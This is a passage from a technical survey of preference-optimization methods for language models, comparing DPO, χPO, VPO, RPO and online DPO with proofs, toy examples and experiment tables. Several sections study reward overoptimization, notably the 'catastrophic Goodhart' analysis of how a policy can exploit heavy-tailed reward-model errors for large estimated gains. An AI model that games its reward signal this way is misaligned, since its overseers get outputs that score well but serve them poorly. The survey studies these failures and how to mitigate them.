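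Suppose the learner has picked the wrong function. DPO's policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r̂/β) and rescales. At β = 0.1, before rescaling, the standard response has weight 0.5 × e^5 = 74.2, the bad one has 0.005 × e^10 = 110.1, and the other two together have 0.5. Finding the χPO policy requires solving z + log z = (r̂ − λ)/β for each response, where λ makes the probabilities add up to one.

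| Policy | Standard | Bad | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 40.1% | 59.6% | 0.20 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 93.4% | 2.9% | 0.47 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.002 |
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 94.9% | 5.1% | 0.47 |

DPO produces a worse model than the one it started from. At β = 0.1, it also lowers the probability of both responses in the data, from 50 to 40 percent for the standard response and from 49 to 0.3 percent for the filler. Practitioners have often seen DPO lower the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses together, and the example shows how extrapolation to unlabeled responses can cause this.

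A larger β helps DPO. The bad response overtakes the standard one only when β is below 0.109, where e^(0.5/β) exceeds 100. At its best setting, around β = 0.22, DPO earns a reward of 0.42, while χPO earns 0.48 at its best setting, around β = 0.07. To show that no β is enough in general, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the best response leads by a very small margin. With a large β, DPO fails to learn this margin, and with a small β, it favors the bad response on the first prompt. For any β, DPO's loss relative to a well-covered policy can shrink no faster than 1/log n, so halving that bound requires squaring the amount of data. For χPO, the loss shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. DPO with an added supervised fine-tuning term also fails on this construction, and the guarantees for that method require a convexity condition that neural networks don't satisfy.

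These are worst-case results. If the learner had picked the correct function, DPO at β = 0.1 would have earned 0.80 and χPO only 0.50. If right and wrong guesses are equally likely, DPO averages slightly more than χPO, 0.50 to 0.48. Even odds overstate the chance of a right guess, though, because a model that searches among many unfamiliar responses tends to find the overrated ones. If the rare 1 percent is split among ten responses, only one of which is good, and the fitted reward favors one of the ten at random, DPO's average drops to 0.41 and χPO's stays at 0.48.

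### A test on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of online posts. They started from a fine-tuned Pythia model with one billion parameters and trained it on about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the trained model's summaries of 512 posts against those in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three runs.

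| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

DPO and χPO perform equally well in the standard setting for DPO, which is one pass over the data at β = 0.05. χPO does better when the settings are poorly chosen. With a tenth of the usual β, DPO's performance collapses, while χPO's drops by only a few points. At the same β, the χPO model also stays much closer to the reference model in KL divergence.

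The experiment mostly used a milder penalty than the theorem. Probability ratios for whole summaries can be huge, which made training unstable, so in five of the six settings the experimenters replaced z with z^(1/4) in the link function. The resulting divergence lies between KL and chi-squared, and they expect it to have a single-policy guarantee with a slower rate. They also tuned this exponent and the weight of the KL term, two hyperparameters that DPO doesn't have. The experiment therefore supports a penalty stronger than KL, but it doesn't show that the penalty should be chi-squared.

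### When reward errors have heavy tails

The guarantees so far assume that rewards lie within a limited range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what can happen when a few responses get enormous scores. They write the estimated reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), and *light-tailed* otherwise.

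If the reward U is heavy-tailed over the reference model's responses and has a finite mean, then for any target average reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. In the proof, the policy's probability of scoring above a high threshold t is raised to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds about c or more to the average reward, while the KL divergence from the reference model goes to zero as t grows.

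Suppose the reference model's responses score above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. For t = 100,000, this probability is 10^(−15). A policy that raises it to one in 10,000 gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.0024. If the tail were exponential, e^(−t), the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves like the reference model in 9,999 responses out of 10,000, so if V is light-tailed, the policy's average true value is almost unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

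The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Under heavy tails, the sum Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no maximum and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Clipping the reward to a fixed range makes Z(x) finite, so a maximum exists, though a weaker form of the problem may remain.

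A chi-squared penalty would guard against this failure in many cases. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain in average estimated reward is at most √(2χ²(π ‖ π_ref)) times the standard deviation of that reward over the reference model's responses. If that standard deviation is finite, as in the example, a small chi-squared divergence rules out a huge gain. The policy above has a chi-squared divergence of about five million.

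Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β goes to zero if X and V are light-tailed and independent and V has no upper limit. Without independence, the conclusion can fail. In their counterexample, V is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has mean 0 and variance 4 for responses with V between −1 and 1, and is zero for the rest. As the threshold on U rises, the average true value of the responses above it goes to zero, the average for all responses, because the highest-scoring responses are mostly those with V between −1 and 1 and large positive errors.

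Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. Rewards for ordinary text from a chat model looked roughly normal. Rewards for random strings of tokens looked light-tailed for one model and ambiguous for the other. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found nothing dangerous. Using the best string 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Overoptimization is still common, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this is because errors and true value are not independent.

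### Why offline learning with a KL penalty can still be near-optimal

The pessimistic method of Zhao and colleagues needs about 1/(βε) labels, multiplied by factors for coverage and the size of the reward class, to come within ε of the best penalized score, where ε now denotes the permitted loss. Ordinary reward maximization needs on the order of 1/ε² labels. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the number of labels needed must grow in proportion to the coverage ratio of the optimal penalized policy, so every method needs single-policy coverage.

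The improvement comes from the curvature of the KL penalty. Near the optimum, a small error in the policy costs only its square, so if a learner uses the reward estimate g, its loss is at most

(1/β) · E_π′[(r*(x, y) − g(x, y))²],

where π′ is the optimal policy for some reward between g and r*. If g is a plain estimate, π′ might favor almost any overrated response, and a bound then needs all-policy coverage. Once the confidence width is subtracted, g is below r* everywhere. Moving from r* toward g then takes probability away from the responses that g underrates most, which lowers the average squared error. The worst case for π′ is therefore the optimal policy itself, and single-policy coverage is enough.

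The same step fixes the four-response example without a chi-squared term. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version, which puts each response's lower confidence bound into the usual KL formula. Unseen responses get a reward of −1. In the example, suppose the data are 100 direct scores instead of comparisons, with 50 for the standard response and about 49 for the filler. With an error probability of 0.1 and β = 0.1, this rule gives the standard response a probability of over 99 percent. The KL penalty caused the problem in DPO only because nothing had lowered the fitted reward of an unlabeled response.

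The fast rate also needs a lot of data when β is small. For S prompts, A responses, n comparisons and a coverage ratio C, Ji and colleagues show that the loss is about SAC/(βn) if β is above √(SAC/n), and about √(SAC/n) if it is below. They prove matching lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors. In the four-response problem at β = 0.1, the optimal penalized policy has C = 119, so the fast rate would begin at around 48,000 comparisons, and the dataset has only 100.

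Most of the advantage disappears if a developer cares about the true reward rather than the penalized score. The best penalized policy can fall short of a policy π* in true reward by as much as β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref). Keeping this gap below ε requires β to be proportional to ε, so the data requirement of 1/(βε) becomes proportional to 1/ε² again. Huang and colleagues measure true reward throughout, and their bound for χPO has this slower rate.

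*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains a more surprising result, a 1/ε rate for offline learning without pessimism. This is possible because the KL penalty caps the coverage ratio at e^(1/β) when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so all-policy coverage holds automatically. However, Ji and colleagues list the bound with the same e^(1/β) factor, which is 485 million at β = 0.05. Such a large factor is consistent with the failure of DPO at small β.

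For chi-squared and other strongly convex divergences, Zhao and colleagues obtain the 1/ε rate without pessimism or any coverage condition. In their simulations and a test on images of handwritten digits, the choice of reference policy mattered for KL but hardly mattered for chi-squared once there was a moderate amount of data. Here too, success means a good score on the penalized objective. The penalty keeps both the learned and the optimal policy close to the reference model, which makes the target easier to reach but less ambitious.

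*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the fast rate to the forward KL divergence, which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses. The method again uses explicit pessimism. This is justified here because a policy that gives one rare response 99 percent of the time and otherwise follows the reference model has a forward KL divergence of about 4.6, however rare that response is.

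χPO's main practical attraction is that it needs no explicit confidence widths, only the probabilities that DPO already uses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) applies the same mixture of chi-squared and KL to data that include ratings, and also obtains single-policy guarantees. Like the KL penalty, though, the chi-squared penalty tracks uncertainty only if the reference model wrote the labeled responses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes this requirement and keeps a single-policy guarantee. Its bound, however, grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is far too large a number for language.

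## How does one change of sign turn pessimism into optimism?

Explicit pessimism and explicit optimism both require a confidence width, which is hard to compute for a large neural network. Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) biases the reward estimate instead. When several reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well, the optimistic version favors one under which the best policy scores high, and the pessimistic version favors one under which it scores low. In the final training loss, the two versions differ only in the sign of one term.

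### A biased reward fit

For a reward function r, let J*(r) be the highest value of J(r, π) over all policies. This is the best penalized score that any model could reach if r were the true reward. VPO chooses the reward function that minimizes

ℓ(r) − s · α · J*(r),

where ℓ(r) is the usual maximum-likelihood loss, α > 0 sets the strength of the bias, and s is +1 for online learning and −1 for offline learning. The idea of biasing a maximum-likelihood estimate toward high values is old. Cen and colleagues take it from a line of research that began with a 1982 paper on adaptive control by Kumar and Becker.

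Comparisons depend only on the differences between rewards, so the optimistic objective could be improved without limit by adding a constant to every reward, and the pessimistic objective by subtracting one. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the responses of a calibration policy, π_cal, to have an average reward of zero. Any reward function can be shifted by a constant to meet this condition, so the requirement doesn't exclude any pattern of preferences.

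J*(r) looks expensive to compute, since it is a maximum over all policies. But by the formula behind DPO, the difference r(x, y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals β log Z(x), which is the same for every response to a prompt. J*(r) is the average of this difference over the responses of π_r, so averaging over the responses of any other policy gives the same number. With π_cal, the reward part averages to zero, and what remains is

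J*(r) = −β · E_cal[log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where E_cal averages over prompts and the calibration policy's responses. Any policy that gives every response some probability is the optimal policy for some calibrated reward function. The fit can therefore run over policies directly, as in DPO, and the restriction on r disappears. Leaving out a constant that involves only π_ref, the loss is

L_VPO(π) = L_DPO(π) + s · αβ · E_cal[log π(y|x)].

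The extra term requires only the model's own probabilities for a sample of calibration responses.

### What the sign does

In the offline objective, the extra term is −αβ · E_cal[log π(y|x)]. Minimizing it is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the calibration responses, which raises their probability. In the online objective, the term has a plus sign, so minimizing it lowers their probability. E_cal[log π(y|x)] equals −KL(π_cal ‖ π) up to a constant, so the offline term pulls the model toward the calibration policy and the online term pushes it away.

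A toy problem from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference. It has three responses, a, b and c, and a dataset with one comparison, in which a beats b. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of π(b) to π(a), so it is lowest when π(b) is zero, but it doesn't determine how the rest of the probability is split between a and c. Adding a supervised term for the winning response, a, determines this split in favor of a. The last row of the table reverses the sign of that term.

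| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| DPO, one of many solutions | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| DPO with the supervised term | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DPO with the sign reversed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With the reversed sign, the model moves to c, the only response without a label. In this example c is the worst response, so the move is a mistake offline, where nothing would correct it. Online, the next labels could correct it. The reversed term keeps falling as π(a) approaches zero, so the loss has no minimum and the last row is a limit. The optimistic version therefore needs a bound on the implicit rewards, or a small α and a limited number of training steps.

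Lowering the probability of known responses may seem an odd way to express optimism. The connection is clearer in terms of rewards. If the estimated reward of a response y rises by a small amount ε, and the rewards are then recentered, J*(r) changes by

ε · (π_r(y) − π_cal(y)).

The optimistic fit thus raises the rewards of responses that the current policy favors more than the calibration policy does, and lowers the others. Uncertainty does not appear in this formula but enters through ℓ(r). When verdicts are split about evenly, n comparisons of a response give ℓ(r) a curvature of about n/4 in that response's reward, so the bias shifts the estimated reward by roughly 4α(π_r(y) − π_cal(y))/n. With α = 1 and a difference in probability of 0.25, the shift is 0.1 points after 10 comparisons and 0.001 points after 1,000. The estimate for a well-tested response therefore barely changes, as would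 also be the case with a confidence interval.

The formula also implies two limits of this kind of optimism. When the policy equals π_cal, the bias does not push it in any direction. If π_cal is the reference model, the term does nothing at the start of training, and later it amplifies any departures from π_cal that the data have already caused.

The other limit is that a high reward adds little to J*(r) if the reference model almost never gives the response, because J*(r) includes the KL penalty. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in a million, all other rewards are zero, and β = 0.1. Raising that response's reward from 0 to 1 increases J*(r) by only 0.002, while raising it from 1 to 2 increases J*(r) by 0.62.

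Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, derived the optimistic term independently. They started with a bonus for the highest reward any response could have, measured that reward relative to the reference model's responses, and added the KL penalty. The result is the online VPO loss with the reference model as π_cal. They also computed the bonus's gradient, which lowers the probability of responses the current model writes, weighting each by π_ref/π. This weight is largest for responses with low implicit rewards, so the bonus moves probability from them toward responses whose implicit rewards are already high. Exploratory preference optimization, from the same period, adds a similar term.

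### The offline version as a worst case

The offline version of VPO picks the reward function that minimizes ℓ(r) + αJ*(r). Since J*(r) is itself a maximum over policies, this is a game:

min over r, max over π, of ℓ(r) + αJ(r, π).

A pessimistic learner would play it in the other order, choosing a policy first and letting an adversary respond with the worst plausible reward function. Cen and colleagues show that the order makes no difference under their assumptions. The expression is convex in r, because J is linear in r and ℓ is convex. It is strongly concave in π, because of the KL penalty. It therefore has a saddle point, a pair (r̂, π̂) from which neither side can gain by deviating alone, and the trained policy π̂ also solves

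max over π, min over r, of J(r, π) + ℓ(r)/α.

Explicit pessimism restricts the adversary to a confidence set, which contains the reward functions whose loss ℓ(r) is within a fixed distance of the minimum. Here the adversary may choose any reward function but incurs a penalty for a poor fit. With α = 100, a reward function that makes the recorded verdicts e times less probable adds 0.01 points to the penalty, so the adversary gains from choosing it only if it lowers the policy's score by more than that. The two formulations match if the size of the confidence set depends on the policy and on α.

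The KL penalty also has an adversary, whose limits depend only on β and the reference model. The adversary in VPO, by contrast, weakens as labels accumulate. Cen and colleagues set α = √N for N comparisons. The misfit ℓ(r) of a given wrong reward function grows in proportion to N, so the adversary's penalty for choosing it, ℓ(r)/α, grows as √N.

Their offline theorem assumes that the reward is linear in d known features and lies between −R and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's penalized score falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times

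[(e^R(√(d + log(1/δ)) + ŵ) + R) · w* + e^R ŵ² + Rŵ + 1] / √N.

Here w* is the confidence width of the optimal policy's average features, and ŵ is the width of the difference between the trained policy's average features and those of π_cal. If both widths stay moderate, the loss shrinks as 1/√N, the same rate as for offline methods with explicit confidence sets. But ŵ depends on the policy that training produces, so the theorem is weaker than a single-policy guarantee. If the comparisons contain no information about some direction in feature space, ŵ² can be as large as 4N, and the bound then grows with N.

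Liu and colleagues have a cleaner result for almost the same method, which they call regularized preference optimization (RPO). Instead of requiring calibrated rewards, they subtract the average reward of a baseline policy, which plays the part of π_cal. They set β = 1/√N and let the adversary respond to each policy. For rewards between 0 and R, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies, up to constants,

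V(π*) − V(π̂) ≲ [e^(2R) (K² + 1) √L + KL(π* ‖ π_ref)] / √N

for any policy π* that the data cover. V is again the average true reward, and L is the logarithm of the effective number of reward functions divided by δ. The coverage number K is the largest factor by which a reward function's error on the responses of π* and the baseline can exceed its typical error on the dataset. It doesn't involve the trained policy, and the reward functions need not be linear.

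### The convexity objection

The theorem of Liu and colleagues is about the policy that does best when the adversary moves second, but training on DPO plus a supervised term solves the game in which the adversary moves first. The two solutions agree if the set of reward functions is convex or close to it, meaning that for any weighted average of two reward functions in the set, the set also contains a function that serves the adversary at least as well against every policy. Linear functions of fixed features satisfy this condition because an average of linear functions is linear. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because the average of two networks' outputs may not be the output of any single network of that size.

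Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without this condition. Their counterexample is the four-response problem on which DPO can favor the bad rare response. If neither rare response appears in the data, the true reward function and the one with "good" and "bad" swapped fit equally well. They also have the same J*(r), so the supervised term cannot break the tie for any α. If training selects the swapped reward function, the trained policy is exactly the bad one that DPO can produce.

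A convex set would also contain the average of the two reward functions, which gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. With 100 comparisons, β = 0.1 and the reference model as π_cal, the average has a J* of 0.18, compared with 0.27 for either original function, so pessimistic fitting would select it. The resulting policy gives the standard response 97 percent of the time and has a true reward of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for DPO's policy. This policy also does best when the adversary moves second. The loss in Huang and colleagues' construction therefore comes entirely from training over a set of policies that excludes this one.

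Their formal result adds a second prompt and covers every α and β. With probability at least 6 percent, the trained policy falls short of a well-covered policy by at least 1/16 if β is at most 1/(2 log n), and by an amount proportional to 1/log n if β is larger. The proof uses an extreme case, a set of only two reward functions, and breaks the tie unfavorably. A large network may be able to approximate the average of two reward functions even though the set of functions it can represent isn't convex. The result rules out a general guarantee for DPO with a supervised term, but it doesn't show how often the term fails on real models.

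Huang and colleagues find it surprising that the optimistic version doesn't need convexity. They point to exploratory preference optimization, which reverses the sign of the supervised term and has an online guarantee for general classes of models. One simple explanation is that the optimistic fit minimizes ℓ(r) − αJ*(r), which is the same as minimizing ℓ(r) − αJ(r, π) over both r and π. Two minimizations can always be done in either order, whereas a minimum and a maximum can be exchanged only under special conditions.

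### Experiments with the supervised term

Developers had added supervised terms to DPO before this theory existed, often because DPO tends to lower the probability of even the preferred responses. Liu and colleagues explain why adjusting β doesn't solve this problem. For each comparison, DPO's gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. Adjusting β changes only the size of that step, whereas adding a supervised term changes its direction.

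They tested RPO on two open models with about seven billion parameters each, one built on Mistral and one on Gemma. The supervised term used the dataset's preferred responses and had a coefficient η of 0.005. By their formula, this coefficient makes the term push on a preferred response about one-hundredth as hard as DPO does at the start of training. Even so, preferred responses kept a notably higher probability throughout training than under DPO. The table reports three measures of quality, all judged by GPT-4 models. MT-Bench scores answers to 160 questions from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares responses to 805 prompts with a GPT-4 model's and corrects for the judge's preference for longer text.

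| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Win rate of RPO against DPO | | 56.0% | | 54.0% |

RPO does better in every comparison, but the margins are small. The last row uses 150 held-out prompts per model, so the standard error is about four points and neither win rate is clearly different from 50 percent. On a separate set of mathematics, reasoning and coding tasks, a variant of RPO matched or beat DPO. The evidence is stronger that RPO gives preferred responses a higher probability, though the added term directly optimizes something close to that.

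Cen and colleagues compared the offline version of VPO with DPO and IPO, another offline method, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. For each training question, they paired the correct answer with each of the three wrong ones. They tuned the settings of all three methods on validation data. They trained two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Google's Flan-T5-XL for 3,000 steps and measured accuracy on 1,172 test questions every 500 steps. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after about 1,000 steps and kept falling. VPO's accuracy held steady and was higher than that of the other two methods.

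Cen and colleagues interpret this as resistance to overoptimization, but their choice of calibration policy suggests a simpler explanation. They set π_cal to the correct answers, so the extra term is supervised training on the correct letter, with a weight of α = 1. DPO only requires the correct letter to be more probable than the wrong ones, so it can shift probability to text that is not an answer, as in the example with a, b and c. A supervised term prevents this shift. The reported baselines do not include supervised training alone, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of pessimism from the benefit of training on the correct answers.

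### The online version and its regret bound

In each round of online VPO, the current model writes one new pair of responses for labeling, and training minimizes the optimistic loss on all comparisons so far. Cen and colleagues measure regret by the penalized score and sum it over T rounds. For linear rewards between −R and R in d features, they prove that with high probability

regret ≤ e^(2R + R/β) · √(κdT),

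up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the largest value of π_cal/π_ref. The average regret per round therefore shrinks as 1/√T, as it does for methods that use upper confidence bounds. Collecting M comparisons per round reduces the bound by a factor of √M.

The proof splits each round's regret into two parts. The first is how much the best score under the true reward r* exceeds the best score under the current estimate r̂. Because r̂ minimizes the biased loss, this amount is at most [ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r̂)]/α, and r* almost always fits the data nearly as well as any other reward. The second is how much r̂ overrates the responses that the current model writes. New labels are collected on exactly those responses, and those labels correct large overestimates. With d features, large overestimates can recur only about d log T times.

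The factor e^(R/β) makes the bound very loose for realistic settings. At R = 1, the whole exponential factor is about 20 for β = 1, 160,000 for β = 0.1 and 3.6 billion for β = 0.05. At β = 0.1, bringing the bound on average regret down to 0.1 would take more than two trillion rounds, even with d = κ = 1 and the logarithms left out.

The part of the factor that depends on β comes from how online VPO collects comparisons. The method measures rewards relative to π_cal, but both responses in each new comparison come from the current policy. If that policy almost never produces anything like the calibration responses, the new labels contain little information about how its most likely responses compare with them. In the example with a, b and c, if the policy always answers c, the labeler can only compare c with itself. With rewards between −R and R, a response can be up to e^(2R/β) times rarer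 under the current policy than under the reference model, and the square root of this factor enters the bound.

Choosing α is also a problem in practice. The value of α in the theorem depends on T, R, d and κ, and it contains the inverse of the same exponential factor. Cen and colleagues leave it to future work to find rules for setting α without knowing these quantities in advance.

### Online experiments

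The clearest test of VPO was on simulated bandits, where the true rewards are known. Cen and colleagues compared it with plain maximum likelihood over 50 runs, in one problem with 10 responses and another with 50 responses and varying prompts. For a suitable α, online VPO had slightly higher regret in the first 100 rounds but lower regret in the long run, as expected from exploration. Offline VPO came closer to the best policy than maximum likelihood at every dataset size. They chose β = 1 for most of these problems and β = 5 for the online problem with varying prompts, to make the differences easier to see. These values are at least ten times the 0.1 they used for language models, and large enough to make e^(R/β) harmless.

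In the first language-model experiment, a small PaLM 2 model learned to summarize posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a larger PaLM 2 model as the labeler. The baseline was online DPO, which collects data in the same way but has no bonus. VPO ran with α = 0.01 and α = 0.1, and its bonus was reduced as training went on. Both methods improved steadily against the original fine-tuned model. VPO's win rate fluctuated more, especially with the larger α, but after 5,000 steps VPO beat online DPO in direct comparison, and the larger α did better.

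The PaLM 2 model that labeled the training data also judged the win rates against the fine-tuned model, so those win rates could have risen because VPO learned that labeler's biases. The experiment also departs from the theorem, which requires a fixed π_cal that is independent of the algorithm. Its calibration responses were the current model's own rejected summaries, which change as the model trains. DPO already lowers the probability of rejected responses, so the bonus partly strengthens that effect. The experiment doesn't measure whether VPO's summaries became more varied or reached regions that online DPO missed.

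Cen and colleagues also trained Zephyr-7B-SFT, an open model with seven billion parameters, for three rounds. They split about 61,000 prompts into four parts, trained with DPO on the first, and used one of the others for each round. PairRM, a small preference model, labeled the new responses. The DPO results in the table come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, VPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, VPO |
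|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53% | 22.53% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12% | 21.84% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19% | 22.15% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO and DPO are best treated as tied on AlpacaEval. VPO's best length-corrected score is 0.34 points above DPO's best, a difference of about three responses out of 805. The standard error of each score is roughly 1.5 points if every prompt counts as a simple win or loss. Without the length correction, DPO's best round is ahead, at 19.88 percent to VPO's 19.58 percent. Cen and colleagues also tried two ways of ranking responses for VPO and reported the better one, which gives VPO a small advantage.

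The scores from each round show no sign of useful exploration either. An optimistic model can collect better data only after the bonus has changed it. In round 1, the DPO-trained starting model generated the new responses, so VPO's two-point lead in that round must have another cause, such as the extra term's direct effect on training, the ranking procedure or chance. The benefit of exploration should appear in rounds 2 and 3, when the optimistic model generates the responses, but VPO's AlpacaEval score was lower in both rounds than in round 1.

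## Why is sampling from the current model not enough exploration?

Online DPO trains on responses sampled from the current model. Labels on these responses correct the model's mistakes about its own behavior, and this alone usually makes online training better than offline training. But a response that the model almost never writes gets almost no labels, however good it is. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that online DPO can therefore miss a much better response for a huge number of rounds. The paper's remedy adds one term to the DPO loss and changes which responses the labeler compares.

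### What online data provide without a bonus

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between online and offline learning in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. For each of four public datasets, they trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters, relabeled the dataset with it and treated its labels as the true preferences. The offline learner trained directly on the relabeled comparisons. The online learner generated its own responses, which were labeled by a smaller preference model trained on the same relabeled comparisons. The online learner's labeler therefore had no preference information beyond what the offline dataset contained. Both learners had 770 million parameters and used the same loss, IPO, which resembles DPO but penalizes squared errors.

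Tang and colleagues compared online and offline learners at equal KL divergence from the fine-tuned model they started from. As the divergence grew, the quality of both learners rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. At a given divergence the online learner was generally better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. They tried many settings for the offline learner and only one for the online learner, which if anything favors offline training.

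Tang and colleagues tested whether the online learner does better because it sees more varied responses. They saved every comparison from the online run, shuffled them and trained an offline learner on them. This learner did little better than the original offline learner, except on a dataset of chat conversations, where it came close to the online one. They also tested whether better responses would help, by having the finished online model write all the pairs and the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. With this loss, a model seems to benefit most from labels on responses that it is likely to write at that point in training.

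The data doesn't have to match the model exactly, since light shuffling did no harm. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) likewise treats online training as a matter of degree. It lets the model that writes the responses lag a chosen number of steps behind the model being trained. Variety also remains a possible explanation. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain imitation of each pair's winner, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. In larger models, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data also narrowed on two of three tasks.

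*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) gives a theoretical reason why a model's own samples help even without new labels. Suppose the reference model writes only two responses, and DPO learns the ratio of their probabilities perfectly but underestimates both implicit rewards by 0.01. Comparing the two responses cannot reveal this error. At β = 0.1, the error moves 9.5 percent of the probability to responses that the reference model never writes, so the KL divergence from the reference model becomes infinite. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model avoids this failure because it measures the KL penalty on responses sampled from the model being trained.

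Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, reinforcement learning keeps the policy's KL divergence from the reference model below 2R′/β. The data then need to cover only policies within that limit, whereas DPO needs them to cover every policy. The limit can still be large. At R′ = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 20, which allows a policy that always gives a response to which the reference model assigns a probability of one in 485 million.

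Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on freshly sampled, unlabeled responses to the DPO loss. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarize posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5 percent as judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4 percent for DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference model was also lower, at 49 compared with 69. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO scored 30.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 and DPO scored 28.4 percent. Part of the advantage of online training thus comes from better control of the KL divergence, which requires no new information about preferences.

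New labels have a further advantage, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes for plain online DPO with large batches and policies that are log-linear in fixed features. Training on a batch moves the model closer to the target policy if the batch is larger than a threshold C. This threshold depends on how poorly a policy as far from the target as the starting model may cover the target. The improved model's responses cover the target better, so the next batch is more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per round. Online DPO therefore needs about C log(1/ε) comparisons to estimate the target policy's parameters to within ε, while any method restricted to comparisons from the starting model needs about C/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these are 4.6C and 10,000C comparisons.

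*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves a related online result for an algorithm that has no bonus and compares one response from the current model with one from the reference model. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, but the bound includes the same factor of e^(1/β) as the offline one, which is about 10^43 at β = 0.01. Kim and colleagues' threshold C can also be exponentially large when the starting model covers the target poorly. Both results therefore allow a very long initial period without useful progress.

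### A good response that never appears

Xie and colleagues show that this delay can occur. Their example has a single prompt and two responses, *a* with a true reward of 1 and *b* with a true reward of 0.5. The reference model generates *a* with probability e^(−1/(8β)). The learner considers only two policies, the reference model and the policy with the best penalized score.

Online DPO starts from the reference model and samples two responses, which are almost certainly both b. Comparing b with itself is uninformative because both policies have a loss of log 2 on it. DPO can therefore keep the reference model, and the next round begins in the same way. This goes on for ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds with a probability of about 37 percent when β is small. During these rounds, the penalized score stays at least 1/8 below the best one. The result holds for β below 0.087.

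| β | Reference probability of a | Rounds without progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

The loss is larger than the proposition guarantees. At β = 0.01, the best policy almost always gives response a. Its score is 0.875 after a KL penalty of 0.125 points, while the reference model scores 0.5. Offline DPO fails in the same way, and so does iterative DPO, which collects a large batch of comparisons from each model instead of a single comparison.

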